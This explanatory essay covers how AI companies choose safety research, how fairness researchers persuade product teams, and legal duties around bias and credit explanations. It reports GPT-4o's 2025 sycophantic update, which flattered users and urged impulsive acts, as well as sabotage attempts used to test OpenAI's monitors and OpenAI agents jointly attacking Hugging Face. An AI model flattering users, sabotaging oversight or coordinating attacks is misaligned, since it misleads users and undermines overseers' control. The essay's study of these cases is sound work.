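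Vallone then moved to Anthropic's alignment team. Her new manager, Jan Leike, had made the same move in 2024 after a dispute over priorities. When a senior researcher leaves, the company loses some of its knowledge of a subject, and a competitor may gain a new line of research without changing its strategy.

### Computing power and staff

Alignment research can use the same expensive chips as product development. Anthropic argues that small models alone are not enough for this research because some dangers may appear only in systems close to human ability. It also says that some safety methods, such as having a model judge its own answers against written principles, work only on large models, and that researchers need to see how a method's effects change as models grow. If that is right, whoever allocates the chips can block a project by not giving it enough of them.

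OpenAI seemed to deal with this in advance by promising a fifth of its computing power to the Superalignment team, but the team lasted less than a year. Leike, who had helped to lead it, resigned in May 2024 and, according to The Decoder, publicly complained that the company had put new products ahead of safety. He was a party to the dispute, so his account is not neutral, but he knew what the team had asked for and what it got. Outsiders can't check this because only the company knows what its chips are running.

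The closure also put particular projects in doubt. The Superalignment team had used GPT-4 to explain what individual neurons did in GPT-2, a much older model. A few months after the closure, Delaney and colleagues could not tell whether OpenAI would continue this kind of work. By then, Leike had announced that he would continue AI-assisted safety research at Anthropic.

Staff numbers limit research in a similar way. If safety teams are roughly as small as Glass.ai estimated, one urgent release can occupy most of a team.

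### Researchers' own judgement

Researchers also drop projects because the results are disappointing. In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team did this with sparse autoencoders, a popular tool for reading a model's internal state.

A language model represents the text it processes as long lists of numbers. A sparse autoencoder is a second, smaller network that rewrites those numbers as a combination of many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to something a person can recognise, such as deception or insecure code. A linear probe is much simpler. It is a weighted sum of the model's numbers, and researchers choose the weights that best separate labelled examples of what they want to detect from other examples.

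Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared sparse autoencoders with linear probes on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike those in the training examples. The autoencoders did worse than the probes, which also took little compute. Because of this and similar work, the team decided to give fundamental research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority "for the moment", though it continued to work on interpretability.

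Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues came to a similar view in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025). Sparse autoencoders at first looked promising for tasks such as finding poor-quality data, but simple methods did about as well. Two people worked on both studies, so they are not fully independent.

The team gave its favoured tool a test that it could fail and acted on the result, which is roughly how research should work. But the choice of test matters. Part of the appeal of sparse autoencoders was that they might reveal things nobody had thought of, while a probe can find only what somebody has already thought to label. Comparing the two at detecting harmful requests gives little evidence about that possible advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues also say that they can't rule out the tool's usefulness for other tasks. Researchers who cared mainly about discovering hidden aims could have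 seen the same results and kept working on sparse autoencoders.

### What the laboratories publish

Published papers give a rough picture of the research these pressures produce. Delaney and colleagues searched a preprint server and the websites of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for papers the companies published between January 2022 and July 2024 on how to develop AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accident. They found 80 and assigned each to the category that fitted best. They also considered how each kind of work might help or hurt a company's reputation, its dealings with regulators and the usefulness of its products.

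| Area of research | Papers | How it might help or hurt the company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better use of human feedback in training | 31 | Makes models more helpful and less offensive |
| Interpretability of a model's inner workings | 19 | Attracts talented staff and may help in designing better models |
| Robustness to unusual or hostile inputs | 10 | Opens up uses where failure is costly |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Provide evidence for regulators and the public |
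| Tendencies to seek power | 3 | Some remedies could make AI agents less useful |
| Honesty | 3 | Makes answers more reliable, but some methods are very theoretical |
| Safety by design, such as systems with mathematical guarantees | 2 | Unlikely to help current products |
| Unlearning dangerous knowledge | 2 | Also helps to remove personal data |
| "Model organisms", small models with deliberate faults | 1 | Could alarm the public and create legal risk |
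| Safety when several AI systems interact | 0 | Useful for agents, but blame for failures is hard to assign |
| Control of models that may be misaligned | 0 | Makes it possible to use models that a company can't fully trust |

Four areas account for 69 of the 80 papers, and each offers companies benefits besides safety. Delaney and colleagues expected research on safety by design, model organisms and interactions between systems to stay neglected unless governments, charities or universities supported it.

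Two years later, the prediction that companies would take up control research if outsiders showed it was promising has held up relatively well. OpenAI now tests its monitors by having Astra attempt sabotage. The lack of papers on interacting systems looks worse now that OpenAI's agents have worked together to attack Hugging Face. But a zero in the table does not mean that nobody worked on the subject. DeepMind had a team for it and had built a set of tests called Melting Pot, which the search missed, partly because the titles lacked the right words. The argument about blame applies better to systems from different companies than to the Hugging Face attack, where every agent was OpenAI's.

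In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) included more institutions and more kinds of safety research. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, by researchers at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and six leading American universities. Using keywords and a language model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability, 383 from the companies and 795 from the universities. They then used the model to sort these papers into eight categories: testing and evaluation, alignment, risks after deployment, ethics and bias, AI agents, interpretability, policy, and privacy and security. For most comparisons they divided each paper among its authors' institutions, so a paper with two OpenAI authors out of four counts as half a paper for OpenAI.

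On that basis, safety made up about 16 per cent of the companies' papers and 12 per cent of the universities'. Other researchers also cited the companies' work far more often than the universities'. Google DeepMind's generative AI papers had more citations than those of the four most-cited universities combined.

The companies concentrated on alignment and testing, while work on ethics and bias was much more prominent at the universities. Deng and colleagues found that staff at companies increasingly described fairness testing as routine. Routine tests seldom lead to papers, so the companies may still have been testing for bias without publishing the results.

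Strauss and colleagues also searched all the papers, not only those on safety, for words linked to eight areas of risk. These words appeared in 4 per cent of the companies' papers and 6 per cent of the universities'. The table gives the counts and, in brackets, the number per 1,000 papers.

| Subject | Universities | Companies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Medicine | 53 (15) | 9 (6) |
| Misinformation, spam and phishing | 53 (15) | 8 (5) |
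| Finance | 36 (10) | 9 (6) |
| Accuracy, including invented facts and coding errors | 28 (8) | 24 (16) |
| Persuasion, flattery, addiction and reward hacking | 16 (4) | 6 (4) |
| Advertising, marketing and hiring | 16 (4) | 5 (3) |
| Disclosure, audits and standards | 15 (4) | 7 (5) |
| Copyright | 3 (1) | 2 (1) |

The study contains two different totals for each group. The rates here use the larger ones, but the smaller ones give the same pattern.

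### Does commercial need distort the agenda?

Strauss and colleagues think a company has reason to study its model in the laboratory rather than in use, where evidence of harm could reduce sales, attract regulators or help somebody who is suing it. As examples of the problems this neglects, they cite lawsuits over chatbots that allegedly encouraged teenagers to harm themselves, nearly 30 copyright cases, and legal work containing invented material. They also complain that Clio, Anthropic's tool for studying conversations, covered people who used the company's own app but not businesses that built on its models.

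They also blame ideology. They think concern about human extinction has led researchers to treat the model itself as the source of danger, and to pay less attention to the product around it and the business that sells it. Google DeepMind's choice of scope fits this description fairly well.

The figures support a weaker conclusion, that companies seem to study harms in use but to prefer those whose fixes also improve the product. Universities have no chatbot to sell, yet they wrote about these subjects only slightly more often than the companies did. This is probably in part because they lack data, a problem Strauss and colleagues rightly emphasise. But the companies matched the universities on persuasion and flattery, and wrote about accuracy twice as often. Customers dislike a model that makes things up, so work on accuracy also improves the product. The numbers are too small to prove that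 companies have this preference, since nine more papers would double their output on medicine.

The keywords are also narrow. The search for behavioural risks used terms such as "sycophancy", "addictive" and "persuasion", but not "suicide" or "emotional reliance", so it could easily have missed a paper on the problem that Vallone studied. Strauss and colleagues also left out system cards, where laboratories report many of their tests for this kind of harm.

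Professional habit may explain some of the gap. Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 for *Studying People to Study AI*. Nearly everyone wanted more evidence about AI's effects on people, but technical researchers tended to value studies of people less than colleagues in other disciplines did, and they worked across disciplines less often. Those who wanted to run such studies lacked time, money and access to participants. The study is weak evidence about companies, because about 71 per cent of the survey sample worked in universities and only one interviewee worked in industry. But it suggests that removing the profit motive would not be enough to get these studies done.

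### Safety research that mainly improves the product

A different complaint is that companies can pass off ordinary product improvement as safety research. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the field's benchmarks made this possible.

They calculated a single capability score for each of 26 chat models from its results on 12 tests of general ability, such as mathematics and common sense. The score was a weighted sum of the results, with the weights chosen to capture as much as possible of the difference between models, and it captured about 71 per cent. They then ranked the models by capability and by their score on each safety benchmark, and compared the rankings. A correlation of 100 per cent means the two orders are identical. A negative correlation means that more capable models tended to do worse on safety.

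| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
| --- | --- | --- |
| QuALITY | The model answers questions about long texts correctly (researchers use it to study scalable oversight) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | It recognises what people consider wrong | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | It avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | It gives the kind of answers people prefer | 78.7% |
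| Discrim-Eval | It treats different groups alike in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| Jailbreaks written by people | It resists them | −31.4% |
| Sycophancy | It does not simply repeat the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology section | It lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability tests had an average correlation of 67.5 per cent with one another. The first four benchmarks in the table therefore track general ability at least as closely as tests designed to measure it. Ren and colleagues conclude that around half of safety benchmarks have this problem. A company could train a larger model in the usual way and present its higher TruthfulQA score as progress on safety.

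They suggest that only some of this is deliberate public relations. People tend to accept anything from a safety team as safety research, and grant applicants have a reason to describe their work in whatever terms the funder likes.

The study shows that companies could mislead people in this way, but it did not examine how companies choose their projects. It also compared different models, whereas a researcher normally wants to know whether a method improves a particular model. If a new training method raises that model's truthfulness without changing its general ability, the correlation across 26 other models is no reason to dismiss it. Chen and colleagues made this kind of comparison when they had Claude reduce alignment failures. Ren and colleagues reply that researchers often start with such controls and later drop them, especially once a benchmark becomes popular.

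Their argument about priorities is more convincing. A truthful model is worth having even if its truthfulness comes only from its size. But if bigger models will be more truthful anyway, a small safety team should probably work on problems that stay the same or get worse as models grow. In this sample, those included sycophancy and knowledge useful for weapons. The models are now more than two years old, so the measurements would need repeating before anyone used them to set an agenda today.

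### Why companies defend this work

Critics have asked whether reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is really safety research. In RLHF, people judge a model's answers, and the model learns to produce the kind they prefer. The method began as safety research and also made chatbots much more useful. Anthropic argues that it still counts as safety research because later safety methods built on it and better-behaved models can help with alignment work. Anthropic adds that developers may invest more in safety if they see that safety work makes their products more valuable.

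A good defence of RLHF is that a safety method that also improves the product is much more likely to reach users than one that makes it slower or less capable. But a company has to value safety for its own sake to adopt methods that offer it nothing else in return. Delaney and colleagues warn that some ways to stop a model seeking power could also make it worse at carrying out long plans, which customers want agents to do.

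Companies also have access that nobody else has. Retraining a frontier model or examining its inner workings requires far more than the ability to send it questions. Company staff can work on a model months before its release and learn from millions of real conversations. Without them, a great deal of safety research would not happen.

But access does not determine which questions outside researchers ask, and they can study some subjects without it. Delaney and colleagues suggest that universities are well placed to improve interpretability methods because they can do this on smaller models. Companies can also share more. Anthropic's pilot with Stanford, Oxford and METR let outsiders choose the questions. Strauss and colleagues propose a regular system in which approved academics could study limited samples of usage records, accredited auditors could see more under confidentiality agreements,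 and regulators could demand whatever they needed. Strauss and colleagues also want legal protection for participating companies, because the records could become evidence in a lawsuit.

### What publication counts cannot show

Both counts leave out unpublished work, and the omissions are unlikely to be random. A company may keep a method secret because publishing it would help competitors or attackers. Delaney and colleagues think secrecy is especially likely for robustness research, where a paper on how a defence works could show people how to get round it. A researcher may also not want to spend weeks writing a paper.

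The number of papers is also a poor measure of effort, because a paper that took one person a month counts the same as one that took a large team a year. Citation counts can be incomplete. The data that Strauss and colleagues used lacked the citations for OpenAI's main paper on RLHF, which had about 13,000, more than the 8,127 for all of Anthropic's papers in the sample combined.

A count of papers doesn't show who chose the research topics. Delaney and colleagues found that Anthropic had written most of the interpretability papers they identified. They suggest that this may have more to do with the company's values and history than with commercial incentives, but the same number of papers could have resulted if the chief executive had ordered the work, or if a few enthusiasts had pursued it and nobody had stopped them. An outsider would need to see which projects the company turned down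 to tell these explanations apart. Publication data also don't show whether anyone used the results. A product team may have ignored a well-known paper or adopted a fix that nobody wrote up.

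## How do researchers get a product team to act on a finding?

A finding helps users only if somebody changes the product, which the researcher usually can't do alone. Product managers decide what engineers work on and for how long, and have often planned the next few months before the finding arrives.

### Turning a finding into a requirement

Suppose a researcher tests the assistant that drafts job references by giving it 1,000 pairs of notes that differ only in whether the name is a woman's or a man's. Every note includes an achievement that the letter should mention, but the assistant leaves it out of 12 per cent of the women's letters and 7 per cent of the men's.

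If a researcher reports only that the model is biased against women, an engineer doesn't know what to change or when to stop. A product team can plan the work more easily if the researcher answers the questions in this table.

| What the team needs to know | Answer for the reference assistant |
| --- | --- |
| Whom does the fault harm? | Women whose former managers send the draft without correcting it |
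| How often does it happen? | If the assistant drafts 20,000 letters for women a month, about 1,000 more of them lack the achievement than if it treated women like men |
| What will the team measure? | The gap between the two omission rates |
| What result is good enough? | A gap of no more than one percentage point in either direction |
| Who will fix it? | A named engineer, with two weeks set aside |
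| By when? | Before the June release |
| What would prove that the fix works? | A repeat of the test with new names and notes, and a check that the assistant has not started to invent achievements |

A researcher who sets the one-point limit without calculating how much the gap could vary by chance might send the engineer back to repair something that already works. Suppose the engineer fixes the fault completely, so that the assistant omits the achievement from 7 per cent of letters for both sexes. In a test on 1,000 pairs, chance alone would still produce a gap of more than one point nearly two times in five, assuming the letters vary independently. With 5,000 pairs, that would happen about one time in 20.

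*Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness* (Deng, Yildirim and colleagues, 2023) describes a product manager who turned some of the team's regular meetings into joint reviews of how the model could fail. The manager looked at the model's false positives and false negatives in the situations where customers would use it. For each step in building the model, the product side supplied a fairness requirement and the engineers supplied a specific guideline for meeting it.

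Some fixes can't be finished before a launch. Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer (2024), in *Minimum Viable Ethics*, interviewed 26 people in the United States who worked on AI ethics at eight technology companies. Several negotiated schedules with product teams, which had to make the essential changes before the release but could spread the slower ones over later releases.

A product team may make a quick patch and never get to the slower repair. One company added a list of blocked words before public demonstrations of its new products, and the list broke other systems. An applied scientist who had seen an emergency patch of this kind thought product teams would choose a patch like that "9 times out of 10" if responsible-AI staff were not involved. The slower repair needs its own engineer and deadline.

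### Translating between roles

Even a well-specified requirement is of little use if the people in the meeting mean different things by "fair". To find out how staff deal with this, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues interviewed 17 people who had worked on fairness with people in other roles, then held five workshops with 12 people, six of whom they had already interviewed. The 23 participants came from 17 companies and included data scientists, designers, engineers and product managers.

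Participants said that the people who built models tended to judge them by their outputs, without thinking much about how customers would use them. Designers and product managers knew more about customers' concerns but often couldn't turn them into tests.

Some participants took it on themselves to explain things in terms their colleagues could understand. A data scientist in healthcare worked with user researchers on a glossary that explained each fairness metric through a real situation in their service. A product manager added examples to the company's general guidelines to show what they meant for software that detects the sentiment of a text. In one set of meetings, a designer drew diagrams while colleagues talked, to show how their different evaluations were connected. The designer said people began to work together because "they finally understood each other's goals".

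This takes a lot of time, and most of the participants' companies did not count it in annual evaluations. An engineer at a small consulting firm got so many similar questions about fairness that they wrote a short course in their spare time, which the firm later gave to all new employees. Some colleagues expected one conversation to settle the matter. When a designer scheduled another fairness workshop, a data scientist asked whether they hadn't already held one and got the answer.

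### Asking without authority

Ethics staff usually have to ask for changes because they can't order them. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, most of them current or former ethics staff at technology companies, and spent about 40 hours at talks, conferences and webinars on the subject. They approached more than 150 people for interviews, but many declined because of confidentiality agreements or advice from company lawyers.

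The interviewees met little open hostility from product teams. Most described the teams as agreeable, and one said everybody was "happy to help". But this willingness often ended when a recommendation threatened the launch date. Some teams acknowledged a criticism and said they would not act on it. Others tried to hand all the work back to the ethics staff, who did not know the model well enough to do it.

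Much therefore depended on personal relationships. One interviewee asked around to find out who had the most influence in a team and made sure that person was in the room when he presented his results. Another described having to remind engineers of what she needed without reminding them too often. Ethics staff also spent more time with teams that cared about the work and sometimes gave up on those that did not, so the least interested teams probably got the least scrutiny.

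Many technology companies often reorganise their teams, which can also undo these relationships. An intern in the study had three bosses in three months. He could not find out what the company had already tried, so he had trouble avoiding repeating it.

The people Ahlawat and colleagues interviewed had similar problems. One needed to test a product, but the product team would not provide test access that matched what customers saw, so the ethics staff had to write software to collect the product's answers from outside. Some interviewees began with small, easily fixed faults in less prominent products, where a team had less to lose by trying something new. Others chose models that fed into many products, so that one repair would reach as many users as possible.

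Company targets make product teams harder to persuade. Managers often judge a team by a few "North Star" metrics, such as revenue or monthly users. The intern in Ali's study worked for a company that depended on keeping people engaged, and his group wanted to slow some activity on the platform to prevent harm. The group had to show that the company would lose more money by doing nothing than by slowing things down. The intern never saw evidence that strong. A product team can often launch a feature on a forecast of its benefits, which is a much lower standard of proof.

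People who object also take a personal risk. One man who had started his company's AI ethics work left because he expected to discover a serious problem close to a launch and have to raise the alarm without protection. Several interviewees thought the pressure was worse for people from marginalised groups, who were often the most committed to the work.

Outside auditors have the same difficulty. Ali and colleagues cite a survey of people who audit algorithms, in which 80 per cent had made recommendations that nobody carried out. The figure doesn't show how often this happens, and an auditor with a long career has probably had it happen at least once.

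### Using procedures that already exist

Ethics staff can rely less on goodwill if they attach their work to something product teams already have to do. A data scientist in the study by Deng, Yildirim and colleagues had written a fairness checklist that the company repeatedly refused to adopt. Every product team already had to answer ten privacy questions before a launch, so the data scientist's group persuaded the privacy team to add some questions about fairness. The group no longer had to convince anyone to fill in a separate form, and people from other teams began to ask how they could work on fairness.

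Participants who used privacy procedures in this way considered it a temporary solution. They wanted a separate fairness review once their leaders supported it, partly because privacy and fairness can conflict, for example over whether to record ethnicity. These participants all worked at companies with at least 25,000 employees, and a start-up may have no privacy procedures to use.

Others used engineers' respect for numbers. One product manager scored each feature from 1 to 10 and gave a low score to any that came without an analysis of fairness or explainability, because engineers "just don't like low scores". This probably produced more analyses, but a team could raise its score by analysing an unfair feature without making it fairer. Several participants who used such figures admitted that the figures left out much of what mattered.

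*Minimum Viable Ethics* reports that at companies with more established programmes, responsible-AI review had become a normal part of a release, alongside privacy, security and accessibility reviews. Some of these reviews were optional at first, and ethics staff were "banging on virtual doors" to get teams to take part. With support from leaders, the reviews later became compulsory. Some staff also agreed shared performance targets with product teams, which gave both sides a reason to do the work.

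Tools can make a finding harder to overlook. Companies often run A/B tests, in which they give two groups of users different versions of a product and compare the results. Some ethics teams added fairness metrics to the software that runs these tests, so engineers could see in one place how a change affected fairness and the business. But an employee whose team had done this said that "having people take action on it" was another matter.

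Ahlawat and colleagues report a similar main finding, that ethics staff have much more control over measuring faults than over fixing them. Fixing a fault may compete with the product team's plans in a way that measuring it does not. One applied scientist who joined a major project three months before its launch recalled being told, "It doesn't matter what you find or what you think. Do your best." The company already had clear ethics guidelines and release procedures.

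### Arguments that win support

A 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covered 161 studies, more than 120 of which reported that companies often gave responsible AI a lower priority than other AI development. Leaders tended to hire people for product and model development first. Those who worked on responsible AI often had to fit into a product team's budget and timetable, so they could do only superficial tests for bias. The problem was worse at start-ups, where staff saw the value of testing for bias but were trying to keep the company in business.

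The review identifies four arguments that practitioners use, or recommend, to get more support. The most direct is to make the work easier. An engineer is more likely to run a fairness test if it is part of the software the team already uses and comes with instructions for dealing with a bad result. For the reference assistant, the researcher could add the 5,000 pairs to the tests that run automatically before each release. The product team would then have very little to do until the assistant failed.

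Many practitioners also argue to senior leaders that responsible AI is good for business in the long run, because it protects customers' trust and the company's reputation and reduces the risk of legal costs. Several of the reviewed studies warn against relying too much on this argument, since a company that does the work for its reputation may stop once it has something to publicise. Some companies had adopted fairness or transparency tools mainly for public relations and left the underlying harm in place.

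Customer demand gives a company a more immediate financial reason to act. In two recent studies, explainability work gained support when staff could show that customers wanted it. If a sales team is about to lose a bank's business because the bank can't explain the model's decisions, the team has a good reason to help the researcher.

Appealing to regulation also works well, especially at companies that already have legal and compliance departments. Practitioners cite both existing laws and laws not yet in force, and can present the work as a condition of selling in a regulated market.

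Most of the evidence for these arguments comes from people describing what worked for them, so it doesn't show which argument works best or how often each one fails.

The people in *Minimum Viable Ethics* used similar arguments. They presented ethics as legal compliance or product quality, and they used crises. One person Ali interviewed rarely said "fairness" or "ethics" to a product team and offered instead to help it "make a better product". This is often honest, and many of the interviewees believed that good ethics and good quality were the same thing.

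During a crisis, such as a public scandal or a tense election, companies gave ethics staff more freedom to change products. Some of the changes lasted. One engineer built a way to distinguish kinds of sensitive content for high-risk periods, and it grew into a permanent project.

### What these arguments leave out

In *Minimum Viable Ethics*, Ahlawat and colleagues conclude that arguments based on quality and compliance lead to some useful work but leave out harms that are legal and don't hurt the business. A product manager who worked on fairness told them that if a fix carried no legal risk and would significantly hurt the product, there was "virtually no way" to get it started.

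Small groups do badly under this approach. An engineer wanted to improve local community content that helped people take part in civic life, but the product team objected that this "little sliver of content" would not affect its main targets. If the reference assistant made mistakes only with Somali names, a team could use the same reasoning to delay the fix, even though each affected applicant would lose just as much.

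Legal compliance can also take staff away from other work. Some interviewees said their teams had moved towards compliance and had too few people left to work on explainability or on giving users more control. One felt that the team was now doing the right thing for the business and for compliance, but not for users.

Protecting the company can make a product worse for some users. An assistant that refuses every question containing the word "gay" will produce fewer offensive replies about gay people, but it will also refuse a gay teenager who asks how to tell his parents he's gay. An interviewee in the study raised this general problem with filters that block words for particular identities.

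A researcher who wants a particular fault fixed this month should probably still use whichever honest argument works. But if every request rests on profit or the law, the company never has to decide what it owes users in cases where neither applies. Ahlawat and colleagues hope that regulation and industry standards will cover more of those cases.

### The product team's case

One reasonable complaint from product teams is that researchers raise objections too late. If the researcher reports the fault in the reference assistant two days before its launch, the manager must either delay the launch or release a product with a known fault. A philosopher who worked on AI ethics told Ali and colleagues that much of the anger at late advice would disappear if the two sides talked earlier. Other interviewees had good experiences joining projects while the team was still deciding what to build.

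But product teams caused some of the delay. They often asked for advice only after they had trained the model. One manager who spoke to Ahlawat and colleagues tried to track launches but found that teams sometimes kept the dates secret.

Vague requirements are another problem. When an interviewee in Ali's study recommended fairness software to engineers, the engineers asked, "What's the threshold? Is it 80%? 85%?" There was often no legal standard or agreed answer, but without a threshold the engineers could not tell when they had finished. A researcher who can't justify a particular number may be able to make a more modest request, such as that a new version be no worse than the current one. That would at least stop the fault from growing while people argue about the right limit.

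The cost of a fix may also be unclear. A fix may require a new dataset, new labels for an old one or several weeks of testing, and ethics staff often have no budget for this, so they ask the product team to pay. Product teams also worry that a fairer model will be less accurate or earn less. One interviewee who worked on trust and safety said he had not seen this happen, but it can, as it did when the bank in the loan example equalised its selection rates. A researcher should therefore estimate the cost of a fix as carefully as the size of the harm.

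Some ethics staff accept that the final decision belongs to the product manager, who also has to consider whether the model is useful and affordable. The two sides sometimes compromise. Before a generative product launched, an ethics team wanted to restrict certain sensitive requests and answers, but the product team considered them an important selling point. The product team kept them but accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice on other parts of the system.

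A director interviewed by Ali and colleagues, who had never consulted his company's fairness team, argued more bluntly that a small team could not keep checking every product. He said that each product team had its own standards and launch reviews, and that ethical problems rarely came up because the company was "well-managed". His point about the workload is fair, but his confidence in the results is harder to accept because academics had repeatedly criticised the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

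He was one of only four people in that study who worked on machine learning but didn't focus on responsible AI. The product managers in the other two studies had all worked on fairness or ethics. So most of what these studies report about managers turning down requests comes from the people who made them, and the managers might describe some of the same meetings very differently.

### The GPT-4o update that users liked

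In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people were using each week. It released the update although some of its testers had doubts, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users and also confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

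The fault came from several changes that had each looked beneficial when OpenAI tested them separately. One of them added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Such ratings can favour agreeable answers, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

OpenAI ran its usual checks before the release. The offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions on subjects such as mathematics, coding and personality, generally looked good. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Experienced staff also talked to the model. Some said it "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style, and none explicitly reported sycophancy.

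OpenAI then had to decide whether a few people's impressions were enough reason to hold back an update with good test results. It released the update because the users in the trial had liked it, and later said this was "the wrong call".

The good A/B test result was weaker evidence than it looked. OpenAI judged the test by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, by which of two answers people preferred, and by how they used the product. A model that has learned to please people will tend to do well on all of these. OpenAI had trained the model on people's approval and then judged it by their approval, so the test was poorly suited to detecting whether the model sought approval too much.

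The testers, by contrast, had only a vague impression. They needed something like the table for the reference assistant, but they could not say whom the fault would harm, how often it would occur or what result would be acceptable. OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and some of its researchers were studying related problems, such as emotional reliance on the model. But its release checks included neither this work nor a test for sycophancy.

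Such a test was possible, since Ren and colleagues had included a sycophancy benchmark in their comparison of chat models the year before. OpenAI could also have given the old and new versions the same hundred bad business plans and counted the replies from each that contained praise. If the count had risen from 20 to 60, the testers would have had a much stronger case, and nobody would have needed to agree on the ideal number.

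The decision was less foolish at the time than it looks now. OpenAI does not say how often testers had felt uneasy about earlier updates that turned out to be fine. If this was common, stopping every update that made a tester uneasy would have blocked many good ones.

OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and completed it the next day. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt (the instructions the model receives with every conversation) to reduce the worst effects quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

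OpenAI published two explanations. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, on 29 April, mainly blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and did not mention the testers' doubts. OpenAI disclosed those in a longer account on 2 May. Willison (2025), a software developer who had criticised the first post as "relatively thin", compared the second to a good report on a service outage. Both accounts are OpenAI's own, but the company had little reason to invent the details in the second that make its decision look worse.

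OpenAI also promised to treat faults such as invented facts and deception, along with problems of reliability and personality, as possible reasons to stop a release, even if A/B results looked good and the only evidence of a problem was a rough measure or testers' judgement. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release had mostly covered direct harm by malicious users, and the company had measured faults such as deception mainly to track its progress. It also began adding sycophancy tests to the release process, planned to let some volunteers try certain updates early, and said it would announce even small updates with their known limitations.

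The new sycophancy tests should make this fault much easier to catch again. The promise to take testers' judgement seriously matters more for faults that nobody can yet measure. But OpenAI did not say how many testers would have to object, or how strongly, so the same argument could easily recur the next time a few of them dislike an update that users enjoy.

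## What changes when lawyers are involved?

Company lawyers read a research finding differently from product teams. They want to know whether the law requires the company to act on it, and whether somebody could use it against the company in court. The same test may show a regulator that the company checked its product and show a jury that the company knew about a fault.

### What lawyers need from researchers

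A lawyer who reviews an advertisement needs to know whether the evidence supports it. In April 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, accused Workado of advertising its detector of AI-written text as 98 per cent accurate. Independent testing on general-purpose writing had found an accuracy of 53 per cent. The Commission said the model was suited only to academic writing, a limit that a researcher could have pointed out to the lawyers after seeing a draft of the advertisement.

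Researchers can often suggest a narrower claim that is less appealing in an advertisement but that the company can prove. If a company wants to call its reference-writing assistant "free of gender bias", a researcher might suggest saying instead that, in a test of 5,000 pairs of letters, the omission rates for men and women differed by less than one percentage point.

Regulators usually want more detail than customers do. They may ask which version of a model was tested, how, and what the company did about the results. A lawyer can't answer these questions from a summary slide, so researchers have to keep their settings and raw results. Lawyers also need to hear about incidents quickly, because some rules give a company only a few days to report them. A researcher who waits until the next monthly meeting to mention a serious failure may make the company miss the deadline.

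### Discrimination law and missing data

In American law, "disparate impact" means more than the ratio of selection rates that goes by that name in fairness software. An employer can break the law without intending to discriminate if its hiring test rejects one group more often and the employer can't show that the test is job-related and necessary for the business. Even a necessary test can be illegal if the employer refused an equally good alternative that did less harm.

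Federal hiring guidelines from 1978 generally treat a ratio below four fifths as evidence of adverse impact, which is probably why engineers ask whether the threshold is 80 per cent. But the ratio alone doesn't prove that a test is legal or illegal.

The law also restricts how a company can close the gap. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores for different races or sexes. In the loan example, the bank equalised its true-positive rates by lowering the cut-off for one group. An employer couldn't do that with a hiring test if the groups were men and women, so its researchers would need a different test or better data.

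Federal agencies now do much less to enforce disparate-impact law. In April 2025 President Trump ordered them to give it low priority. In December the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its rules for organisations that receive federal money, and the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau has moved to take it out of the lending rules. Workers can still sue, because Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991 and the president can't repeal a statute. Many states also have laws of their own. In May 2025 a federal judge in California let job applicants aged 40 and over join a nationwide claim that Workday's screening software put them at a disadvantage, which Workday denies. A fairness researcher can therefore still warn managers about lawsuits, though a federal investigation is now less likely.

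To test for disparate impact, a company has to know who belongs to which group. *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* (Andrus and Spitzer, 2020) reports on semi-structured interviews with 38 people who worked on algorithmic fairness or close to it. Many lacked the demographic data they felt they needed, although nearly every fairness toolkit requires such data or a substitute for it. Some had no access to any personal data, while the law required others to collect demographic data and use it to check for discrimination.

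American credit law generally forbids lenders from asking applicants for ordinary consumer loans about their race or sex, but requires most mortgage lenders to collect that information. A bank may therefore be able to measure a gap by race or sex in its mortgages but have to guess at the same gap in its car loans.

Andrus and Spitzer report that their interviewees also had to consider how to define the groups, what would count as meaningful consent, and whether a private company should infer anybody's ethnicity at all. They do not conclude that companies should simply collect more demographic data. A lawyer who refuses to release such data may be protecting people from real misuse, even though the refusal leaves any bias unmeasured.

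### Explanations that the law requires

When an American lender refuses someone credit, the rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act give the applicant a right to the specific main reasons. Telling applicants only that they failed to reach the required score is not enough. For Maria, the applicant in the SHAP example, "too many missed payments" and "income too low" would probably be specific enough.

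The reasons a lender gives for refusing an applicant must be factors it actually used. The conditional version of SHAP can attribute a refusal to the applicant's postcode even when the model never uses it, so a researcher who relies on that version to explain refusals could cause the lender to give a false reason.

The official commentary on the rules describes two acceptable ways to choose the reasons for a points-based decision. The lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants, and name the factors on which she fell furthest below that average. The two comparisons can produce different reasons, as SHAP can when a researcher changes the background records, so a choice that looks purely technical can determine what the bank tells Maria.

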